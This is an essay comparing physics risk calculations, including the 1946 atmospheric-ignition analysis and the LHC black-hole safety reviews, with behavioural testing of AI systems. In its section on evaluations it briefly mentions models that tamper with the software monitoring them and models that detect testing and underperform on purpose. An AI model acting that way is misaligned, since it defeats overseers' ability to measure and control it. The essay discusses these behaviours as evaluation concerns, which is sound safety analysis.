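# Calculating catastrophic risk from physics and testing for it in AI systems

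## Calculating a risk and testing for one

Some experiments and technologies could kill much or all of humanity if they went wrong. Nobody can measure such a risk by repeated trials, so the people responsible have to assess it beforehand. Physicists have done this by calculation. During the Second World War, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat might start a fusion reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Using what they knew about nuclei and radiation, and without needing an explosion, they calculated that air loses energy too fast to sustain such a reaction. Three physicists set out the argument in a 1946 report. Other physicists did similar work before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began colliding particles.

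AI companies judge their systems mostly by testing them, with no equation to predict the results. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer's staff ask it for that help in many wordings and with various tools, and specialists grade the replies.

A calculation can estimate risk under conditions that nobody has produced, though the estimate is unreliable if the physics differs there. A test needs much less theory but covers only what the testers thought to try.

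### Bounds and best estimates

A best estimate of a risk is the value someone thinks most likely, and the true value may be higher or lower. An upper bound is a limit that the true value cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold.

Suppose an experiment can do harm only if it produces a certain particle and the particle survives long enough to reach ordinary matter. Well-tested theory limits the chance of producing the particle to 1 in 1,000, and specialists think the real figure is nearer 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured how often the particle survives, but the specialists guess 1 time in 100. Their best estimate of the risk is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. To calculate an upper bound, they must use the largest chance of production that the theory allows and assume that the particle always survives, since they know nothing firm about survival. The bound is 1/1,000 ×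 1, or one in a thousand. The two figures are compatible, and the true risk could be zero. A badly wrong guess about survival would invalidate the estimate but not the bound, while an error in the theory could invalidate both.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the mathematical physicist Adrian Kent stressed this distinction in the dispute over RHIC. The physicists who defended the collider had argued that astronomers would have seen certain disasters if the risk were larger than some value, and had seen none. That reasoning gives upper bounds on the risk, and the true risk could still be exactly zero. Kent proposed judging a bound by whether you would go ahead if you knew that the true risk was equal to it. Suppose the harm in the example would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 at the best estimate and 10 at the bound, so the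 bound alone is reassuring only to someone who would accept an experiment certain to kill ten people. Kent concedes that large benefits might justify a risk that fails this rule, but the experiment's defenders would then have to argue for the benefits and could no longer call the risk negligible.

Both kinds of figure depend on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

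P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its reasoning is seriously flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed. One statistical study of biomedical papers gives some evidence about how often serious flaws occur. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physics may do better. There is almost no evidence about the chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admit, so the formula seldom yields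 a trustworthy number. It does show that once a reported risk is much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the report, the quality of the argument matters far more than the exact figure.

### Cross sections

Physicists can calculate bounds of this sort because they have spent decades measuring how particles behave. They often need the cross section, a measure of how likely two particles are to react when they meet. It has the units of an area, so one can picture the incoming particle as a point and the nucleus as a disc, where a larger disc is more likely to be hit. The disc need not match the real size of the nucleus, and even a large nucleus has a tiny cross section if it rarely reacts. The cross section usually changes with the energy of the collision.

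Nuclear physicists measure cross sections in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres, about the area that a uranium nucleus presents to an approaching particle. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei, so a particle with a cross section of one barn for reacting with nitrogen travels about 250 metres, on average, before reacting, and one with a cross section of two barns travels about 125 metres. Where nobody has measured a cross section, as nobody had for two colliding nitrogen nuclei in 1946, physicists can calculate with a value that they believe to be too high.

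### Why the makers of a network cannot calculate what it will do

AI developers have no comparable table of measured quantities. Today's general-purpose systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight. To train a network, developers feed it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compare its output with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, then train the network further by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not. During training, the network acquires internal patterns, or features, that help it reduce its errors. Programmers do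 not write these features, and training produces no description of them.

When training ends, the developers can read every weight and follow any single calculation, since it consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. But they have no way to derive a general statement about behaviour from the weights, for instance that no input will draw out working instructions for a nerve agent. One weight means nothing by itself, and an ability may depend on millions of them together. To find the output for a given input, the developers run the network on it, and there are far more possible inputs than anyone could run.

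The physicists of 1946 were in nearly the opposite position. They did not know where a single molecule of air was, but they did not need to, because temperature and density determine how fast nuclei react and how fast the air loses heat. AI developers know every part of a network exactly but have no equivalent of temperature. They can forecast fairly well how a network's average error will fall as they make it larger, but they cannot tell from the average which abilities will appear. The safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, acknowledges that how and why models acquire new capabilities "is often difficult to predict, even for developers".

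Even a complete theory of the network would leave much of the risk undetermined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's abilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. The calculation of fusion in air did not have to account for an opponent's behaviour.

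### Testing instead

A behavioural evaluation gives an AI system tasks or situations and records what it does. Some evaluations test capability, for example whether a model can break into a practice computer network. Others test propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it tampers with the software that monitors it.

The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out all that a model can do. (Risk analysts also use the word for collecting probability judgments from human experts.) A model that fails a hacking exercise at the first request may succeed when testers let it run code, give it a hundred attempts or train it briefly on similar exercises. Success therefore shows that the model can do the exercise, but failure shows only that it failed under the methods the testers used.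 Evaluations thus give a lower bound on a model's abilities, while an argument for safety needs an upper bound.

Better elicitation raises the lower bound on a model's ability, and testers may hope to bring that bound close to the model's true ability, but some models make this harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists as one of its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may perform below its real ability. Tests often err in the other direction too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the way good test scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work.

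Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. They publish the results and their judgments of the risk in a system card. A threshold is not a probability, and developers usually don't attach a number to it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" to somebody building a biological weapon, a phrase that identifies the right concern but leaves companies to decide how much help is meaningful.

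### Whether anyone has a method for extinction risk

AI Impacts' December 2023 essay *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares AI with the atomic bomb and RHIC, and finds that AI researchers, unlike the physicists, had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. Nuclear physics had a firm theory to start from, while the study of intelligence has none, and data are scarce because no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all of humanity. Among the opinions the essay collects, two researchers who call themselves optimists put the risk at about 1%, and the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano puts it at 10–20%. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers extinction nearly certain if a powerful AI is built with current techniques.

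This comparison is slightly generous to the physicists. They could show that one particular process would die out in the atmosphere, but, as Kent observes, no one could derive a probability of catastrophe from the 1946 report.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each published probability of an AI catastrophe is one person's judgment, reached without a standard method. The best evidence for this comes from September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI, although developers are supposed to use state-of-the-art methods under the European Union's code of practice. Several of them had built leading proposals in the field, which makes the admission more credible.

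Methods for estimating AI risk have multiplied since 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists several, including one that uses expert judgment to convert scores on a hacking benchmark into risk estimates and another that sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and severity, but it still calls such work "nascent". Most of these methods address narrower matters than extinction, such as the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Nobody can yet check them properly against events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

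Any such number also needs a clearly defined event and period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be improbable in a single use of a system but probable over a year of use by a whole population. If each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful and there are a billion independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one harmful conversation in the year is about 63%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that extinction figures are informative only with a clear time horizon, deployment assumptions and definition of the outcome.

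### Four questions for any assessment

Calculations and tests can both fail, and the failures have enough in common that one set of questions serves for both:

1. Had anyone tested the theory in the relevant conditions?
2. Was the list of hazards complete?
3. Did the assessors replace the unknowns with worst cases?
4. Did anyone check the work independently?

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows why a good theory has to hold in the conditions where it is used. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. According to Ord and colleagues, he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown, and his answer was more than a hundred times too low. An AI developer has no such theory of the network and relies instead on the assumption that the model will behave in use as it did in testing.

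AI risk models fall furthest short of older engineering in how completely they list the ways a system can fail. Designers of reactors and aircraft can specify most of the ways their machines can fail, because they know the parts and limit the conditions of use. Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for general-purpose AI. Participants in their workshop suspected that many current risk models therefore produce minimum figures, since the modellers add up the risk from the scenarios they chose and count all other risk as zero.

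Using worst-case values turns an estimate into a bound, as with the assumption that the particle always survives. Assessors can instead use the low end of an uncertain probability to spare a company unnecessary rules, but then the figure gives no protection. Even the most pessimistic value helps little if the model leaves out the process that matters. Ord's group therefore considers conservative inputs insufficient and puts great weight on checking.

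They recommend checks such as having other people redo the calculation, reaching the same limit from a separate theory, and pitting a team that tries to show danger against one that tries to judge neutrally. Calculation errors happen in serious projects. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Repetition alone is a weaker check than it seems, since biologists miscounted the human chromosomes as 48, rather than 46, for more than thirty years. Kent also wants the acceptable bound on risk agreed before the experiment is ready, and he wants the debate to include experts who have no stake in whether it goes ahead.

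## Trinity: the calculation that the air would not burn

The worry about burning the atmosphere began in the summer of 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium's. Edward Teller, one of the group, was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei combine and release energy. He asked what a fission bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they collide hard enough to react. If the bomb started such reactions, their energy might heat the neighbouring air until it reacted too.

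*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at Berkeley and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, took the idea that the air might burn to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer accepted this quickly. Compton remembered more doubt. In his memoir, cited in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), he and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed experiments to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen, but nobody ran those experiments before the first test.

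The theoretical work went on, and Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947, describes a calculation from early in the project. It considered only the most energetic possible reaction and assumed the largest cross section that theory allowed. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At 3 MeV (million electron volts), equivalent to a temperature of about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Hawkins and his co-authors considered the impossibility of igniting the air "assured by science and common sense".

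On 16 July 1945 the laboratory exploded its first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives the accepted yield as about 21 kilotons of TNT. Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that his worry that day was whether the initiator, which starts the fission, would work. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculations put the chance of disaster at slightly under three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe denied there had ever been such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible".

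The full argument that survives is in LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, after the test, and which was then classified. Their wartime reasoning was probably similar, but it may have differed in detail. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because conclusions about the test had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty.

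### The energy that nitrogen could supply

A burning region of air can spread only if each newly heated part produces more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated for each temperature how much energy a nitrogen nucleus would gain per second from fusion and how much it would lose. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and the reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

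They also adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The reaction that releases the most usable energy produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which together carry 17.7 MeV. The authors assumed that every reaction released this much, although some would release less.

The cross section was the largest unknown. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the geometric cross section, which is the target area if two nuclei react whenever they touch. For two nitrogen nuclei it is about 2 barns.

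This replaces an unknown with a physical maximum, which can be trusted here because at energies of several MeV the quantum wavelength of a nitrogen nucleus is much shorter than the nucleus is wide. The nuclei therefore collide rather like small solid balls, which cannot react more often than they touch. The same reasoning would fail for slow neutrons. Their wavelengths are long and no electrical force repels them, so some nuclei absorb them as if those nuclei were hundreds of times larger than their real size. Using the limit therefore required first knowing which kind of collision was involved.

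Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge. To touch, two nuclei need a collision energy of 8 to 9 MeV, the height of the Coulomb barrier. Nuclei with less energy can occasionally pass through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, but the chance drops steeply as their energy falls. George Gamow worked out the theory of this process in 1928. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives two versions of the calculation. One allows for the barrier, and the other ignores it and uses a cross-section of 2 barns at every energy, which greatly overstates the reaction rate in cooler air.

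They then looked for other reactions that might add energy. Oxygen and the rare gases are much more stable than nitrogen and would yield little. Hydrogen worried them more, because an explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam. A hydrogen nucleus, a single proton, can react with nitrogen, but the most energetic version needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. The products of the first reactions could also strike fresh nitrogen, but the measured cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles hitting nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. They judged that none of these reactions could add significantly to the 2 barns they had already assumed.

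### The energy that the air would lose

At such temperatures air is a plasma, in which the electrons have come loose from the nuclei. An electron that passes close to a nucleus swerves and gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Because air is very transparent to these X-rays, they carry energy out of the heated region.

Trapping the radiation would not keep the reaction going either, because hot radiation takes up a huge amount of energy. If all the nitrogen in some volume of air fused, releasing 17.7 MeV per pair of nuclei, and no X-rays escaped, matter and radiation would settle at a common temperature of only about 17 million degrees. That is thousands of times too cool for nitrogen fusion to sustain itself.

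The reacting air is therefore dangerous only while its nuclei are much hotter than its radiation. The calculation assumes, again pessimistically, that all the energy of the reactions goes to the nuclei first. The nuclei then pass it to the electrons slowly, because an electron is about 26,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus and takes little energy from each collision. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

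The margin is much smaller because the electrons are much cooler than the nuclei and so radiate far less energy. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei at 10 MeV, they would radiate roughly a hundred times more energy than fusion could supply.

### The balance at 10 MeV

The safety factor is at its lowest around 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, so this is the temperature to work through. The energy gained by each nitrogen nucleus per second is

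gain = ½ × N × σ × v × Q.

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section σ is 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The average speed v at which two nuclei approach each other is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, some 6% of the speed of light. The product of N, σ and v is about 150,000 reactions per second for each nucleus. Q is 17.7 MeV, and the factor of ½ accounts for two nuclei sharing each reaction. The gain per nucleus is therefore about 150,000 × 8.85, or 1.3 million MeV per second.

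The loss can be found by setting the energy the electrons receive from the nuclei equal to the energy they radiate. With present-day formulas, the two are equal when the electrons are at a little under 0.5 MeV. Each nucleus then loses about 2.8 million MeV per second, and the safety factor is roughly 2.

Using the formulas of their time, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a margin of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, and in their abstract they called the fall to this value "disquieting". Their figure assumes a cross section of 2 barns, the full 17.7 MeV from every reaction and no loss except bremsstrahlung. Allowing for the Coulomb barrier makes little difference at this temperature, because nearly four in five collisions have enough energy to overcome it. In the body of the report, before including further losses, they also wrote of a margin of only about 2.5 and asked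 for better measurements of the cross section.

The gain is proportional to the cross section. At 10 MeV the loss was only 1.6 times the gain calculated with a cross section of 2 barns, so a true value of 3.2 barns would have made the two equal. The conclusion at that energy therefore depended on the argument that 2 barns was an upper limit. If 2 barns had been only a best estimate, a margin of 1.6 would have given very little assurance.

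### Compton scattering and the size of the fireball

Another energy loss increases with the size of the hot region. An X-ray leaving a large enough volume of hot air is likely to bounce off an electron. In this process, called Compton scattering, a very hot electron usually loses energy to the X-ray. A low-energy X-ray travels about 50 metres through air before it scatters, so the effect is weak in a small fireball and strong in one a few hundred metres wide. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that this loss would stop the burning before the reaction had gone far compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

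A small fireball has a different problem, because the alpha particles that carry most of the energy escape before heating the air. In the calculation, the burning could not sustain itself unless the bomb first heated a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. That sphere contains around 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei and seven times as many electrons. Bringing the nuclei to 10 MeV, with the electrons at their lower temperature, takes the energy of more than 30 million kilotons of TNT, about 1.5 million times the yield of Trinity. At most 1% of a fission bomb's energy was estimated to be available for this, so the requirement rises to roughly 150 million Trinity bombs.

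This margin is far larger than 1.6, but it depends on the bomb. Teller was already thinking about a "Super", a bomb that would burn deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" warned that it might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy goes into radiation. The paper also considered a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into oxygen and carbon. These products are heavier than alpha particles and stop sooner, so the bomb would need to heat a sphere of about 7 metres, with a volume more than 500 times smaller. That would take some tens of megatons. The largest hydrogen bombs later reached this yield, although no real bomb puts all its energy into the nuclei of the nearest few metres of air.

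For that reaction, the energy balance offers better protection than the size of the fireball. The reaction releases about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, so by the same arithmetic the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7. Each part of the argument partly makes up for weakness in the other. An argument from the size of the bomb also needs a reliable forecast of the yield, which physicists did not have for the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

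### Bethe's argument from cooler air

In March 1946, five months before LA-602, Bethe (1946) published an argument prompted by public worry about the US Navy's coming atomic tests at sea. He started from the temperature a bomb would produce, rather than asking whether air could burn at any temperature. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, which dilutes its heat, so he estimated that the surrounding air or water would reach about a million degrees, compared with his figure of 20 million for the centre of an ordinary star.

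Nuclear reactions become much slower as the temperature falls. Even at the temperature of a star's centre, the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel and are at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Bethe calculated that water at 20 million degrees would lose heat to radiation at least 10²⁶ times faster than the most probable reactions could supply it. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, but a small volume of hot water would lose its heat almost at once.

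The margins of 10²⁶ and 1.6 differ because they assume different air temperatures. Bethe's 10²⁶ applies to air about as hot as a bomb was likely to make it. The margin would still be 1.6 if a bomb could make the air a hundred thousand times hotter than that, so a reader who doubts the estimate of the bomb's temperature still has the smaller margin.

Bethe also answered the objection that his calculation extrapolated too far from known physics. The collisions that mattered were less energetic than those laboratories already studied, and he thought it much safer to extrapolate downwards, where Gamow's theory had worked well, than upwards, where new phenomena were sure to appear. He saw the main danger as a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, the result was many powers of ten too low for a chain reaction.

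Bethe's other check was the stars, which contain plenty of the same elements as air and water. If those elements could react quickly at up to 20 million degrees, the stars would already have consumed them. Bethe rated this as supplementary evidence only, because astronomers had inferred the temperatures inside stars partly from theory. The check applied to bombs that reached temperatures like those inside stars, and he insisted that anyone proposing a much improved bomb would have to do a detailed calculation for it first.

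### What remained to be measured

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller similarly concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they left open a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had assumed. They also pointed out that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, they considered further work highly desirable.

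Kent thinks that the analysis "fairly definitively refuted" the danger, and the physics supports him. Still, the analysis called for experiments more than a year after the Trinity test. The usual story, in which a blackboard calculation ends the worry, leaves this out. Michael Wiescher, interviewed for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), says that during the early tests people "did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", and that these turned out to be "pretty good".

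According to Wiescher's lecture *Historical Developments and Moments in Nuclear Astrophysics*, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen in the 1950s and measured how often they fused. The laboratory had installed an 86-inch cyclotron, a machine that accelerates nuclei in a spiral, in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb. The physicists did the same experiment with oxygen because underwater explosions had raised the question of whether oxygen in the sea might burn. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the measurements mattered.

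Wiescher and Langanke report that the chance of fusion turned out to be lower than the geometric value. Later work suggests that the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen does not rise much above one barn. Using one barn instead of two raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 3. The upper limit used in 1946 was high enough, though a best estimate made then might have been too low.

The largest explosion so far, the Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961, did not ignite the air either. This is weaker evidence than the cross-section measurements, which apply to every bomb rather than just one. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated what it would take to make a planet burn. They found that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. An ocean with about 20 times as much deuterium as the real one could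 burn, but only if set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so the check was not wholly independent, though its method was different and more general.

### The carbon that nobody counted

A fission bomb releases an enormous number of neutrons, and some of them react with nitrogen in the air. When a neutron enters a nitrogen-14 nucleus, it can knock out a proton and leave carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Cosmic rays produce the same reaction in the atmosphere all the time. Each reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and no new neutron, so it cannot start a chain reaction.

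Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look at neutrons striking nitrogen, and used the measured cross sections to show that such collisions would add little energy to the burning. Wiescher and Langanke therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the three did not consider this reaction. But the three did not ask what the bomb's own neutrons would leave behind in the air if no burning took place. Their warning about contamination concerned a nitrogen reaction that started and then stopped.

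By the 1960s the tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. It then fell quickly as plants took the carbon in, and archaeologists and other scientists now use the peak as a marker for dating. The omission did not affect the bound on ignition, because the calculation already allowed for more energy than this reaction could supply. But the bound covered only ignition, not other ways a bomb could damage the atmosphere, such as producing carbon-14.

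## The colliders: relying on Hawking radiation, then doing without it

Critics of the LHC feared that it would create a black hole smaller than a proton, which would sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. Nobody had ever made such a black hole, whereas the atmosphere calculation dealt with nuclei that laboratories could already study.

### Why a collider might make a black hole

The edge of a black hole is its horizon, and nothing inside it can escape. In Einstein's theory of gravity, the horizon's radius is proportional to the black hole's mass, and is about 3 kilometres for a black hole as heavy as the Sun. The CERN laboratory designed the LHC to collide protons with a total energy of 14 TeV (trillion electron volts). A black hole with all of that energy would have a radius of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. Quantum mechanics spreads 14 TeV over at least about 10⁻²⁰ metres, which is more than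 10²⁹ times too wide to form a black hole. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, therefore concluded that on Einstein's theory alone the LHC had no chance of making one.

Some theorists have proposed that space has extra dimensions, curled up too small to notice, and that only gravity spreads into them. At large distances gravity would follow Newton's law, so halving the distance between two objects would make the pull four times stronger. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions the pull would grow faster, and with two extra dimensions, halving the distance would make it 16 times stronger. Gravity could then be weak between everyday objects but very strong at 10⁻¹⁹ metres, a distance the LHC can reach.

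Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated how large the extra dimensions would have to be for this to happen at about 1 TeV. The radius would be about half a millimetre with two extra dimensions, about 4 nanometres with three, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the size of an atomic nucleus, with seven. They think most physicists consider such theories fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

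In 1999, during the dispute over RHIC, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC, then under construction, might do so if extra dimensions existed. The legal scholar Eric Johnson tells this history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a chapter on how courts should judge such experiments.

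### Why a small black hole should vanish

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit particles, as hot objects do. In the usual picture, quantum mechanics creates pairs of particles next to the horizon. One of each pair falls in, the other escapes, and the black hole loses mass. Its temperature is

T = (n + 1) × ħc / (4πk × r),

where r is the radius of the horizon and n is the number of extra dimensions. The other symbols are constants of nature: ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Because r is in the denominator, a smaller black hole is hotter. One with the mass of the Sun, in ordinary space, would be at 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero. That is colder than the space around it, so it absorbs more than it emits. A collider black hole would be very different. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008) takes the example of a 5 TeV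 black hole in a theory where gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. With two extra dimensions its radius would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres and its temperature about 2 × 10¹⁵ degrees, more than a hundred million times that of the Sun's centre.

A hotter black hole also evaporates sooner. It emits a particle about once every r/c seconds, the time light takes to cross its radius r, and each particle carries energy roughly proportional to 1/r, so the black hole loses energy at a rate roughly proportional to 1/r². In ordinary space its mass is proportional to r, so its lifetime is proportional to r³, and a black hole half as wide lasts an eighth as long. Extra dimensions change the exponent, but smaller black holes still evaporate sooner. At collider energies the predicted lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, during which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

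Such a black hole would have no time to grow. *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008) finds that a 10 TeV black hole would lose mass at least 10³⁰ times faster than it gained it, whatever the number of dimensions. By comparison, the lowest margin in the atmosphere calculation was 1.6. But the factor of 10³⁰ applies only if black holes do evaporate.

Experiments at the LHC have not settled that. *Search for Microscopic Black Hole Signatures at the Large Hadron Collider* (2010) looked for the sprays of particles that an evaporating black hole would leave, and excluded black holes with masses below 3.5 to 4.5 TeV in the models it considered. Because the search relied on evaporation, its result provides little information about black holes that do not evaporate.

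### How settled evaporation was

CERN's first safety report on the LHC, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003), by Blaizot, Iliopoulos and four colleagues, found "no basis for any conceivable threat". According to Johnson, the report's conclusion about black holes relied on Hawking radiation, which a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation called into question the next year.

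Hawking's derivation had a gap. He traced the outgoing radiation back towards the horizon, where its wavelength shrinks without limit and soon becomes shorter than the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space and time to fail. Ellis and colleagues also acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect the radiation from a black hole.

Theorists had since reached the same result by other routes. Some derived the radiation without using these very short waves. Others assumed different physics at short distances and found that the radiation still occurred. Others still studied fluids in which sound cannot escape from a region, just as light cannot escape from a black hole, and found a precise analogue of Hawking's effect. Giddings and Mangano quote a summary of this work that calls the derivation "shaky" and the effect "almost certainly right".

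They also give a more general argument that does not need Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a particle decays unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks would have no conserved property that ordinary particles could not carry away, so it should decay into them, and nothing in the theory would slow the decay. This is a strong case, but it is entirely theoretical.

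Johnson writes that after 2004 CERN "stopped relying on Hawking radiation as a safety rationale", but the 2008 review still relied on it in part. Ellis and colleagues first argued that any black hole should evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector, then asked what would happen if one were stable. Johnson suggests the changing arguments may show that physicists were reasoning towards a result they wanted. They may have been, but the new argument still strengthened the case, because it could be right even if Hawking was wrong.

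### Supposing that evaporation fails

Giddings and Mangano supplied that argument. They thought a stable black hole was very nearly impossible, but they assumed that the LHC could make one and calculated what it would do.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 10²² times with at least the energy of an LHC collision. These collisions don't by themselves show that the LHC is safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light, while a few from the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. If a fast black hole carried a charge, electric forces would stop it in the Earth or, if it was heavy, in the Sun, and the Earth and Sun have both survived for billions of years. A neutral one would pass straight through. Giddings and Mangano therefore concentrated on neutral black holes, although the process that would remove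 the charge depends on quantum principles much like those behind evaporation.

Suppose the Earth captures such a black hole, which then falls back and forth through the planet. If it absorbed only the particles that touched its horizon, it would have to travel about 3 million kilometres through rock to gain 1 TeV, the mass of about a thousand protons. To grow faster, it must pull in matter from far outside the horizon, where it acts as a small, heavy object. Physicists know well how matter responds to such an object, so they can calculate the black hole's growth without a theory of the horizon, where the doubts about Hawking's derivation arise.

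The mass M grows at the rate

dM/dt = π × r² × ρ × v,

where r is now the capture radius, the distance within which the black hole pulls matter in, ρ is the density of the Earth and v is the black hole's speed. Most of the work lies in finding r. At first the black hole has to tear single nuclei out of the rock. The electrons around a nucleus hold it in place roughly as a spring holds a weight, so Giddings and Mangano calculated how close the black hole must come for its gravity to overcome the spring. They assumed that it swallows the whole nucleus and that no electric charge builds up to repel the next one. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, they treated the Earth as a fluid that flows in freely and ignored the stiffness of rock.

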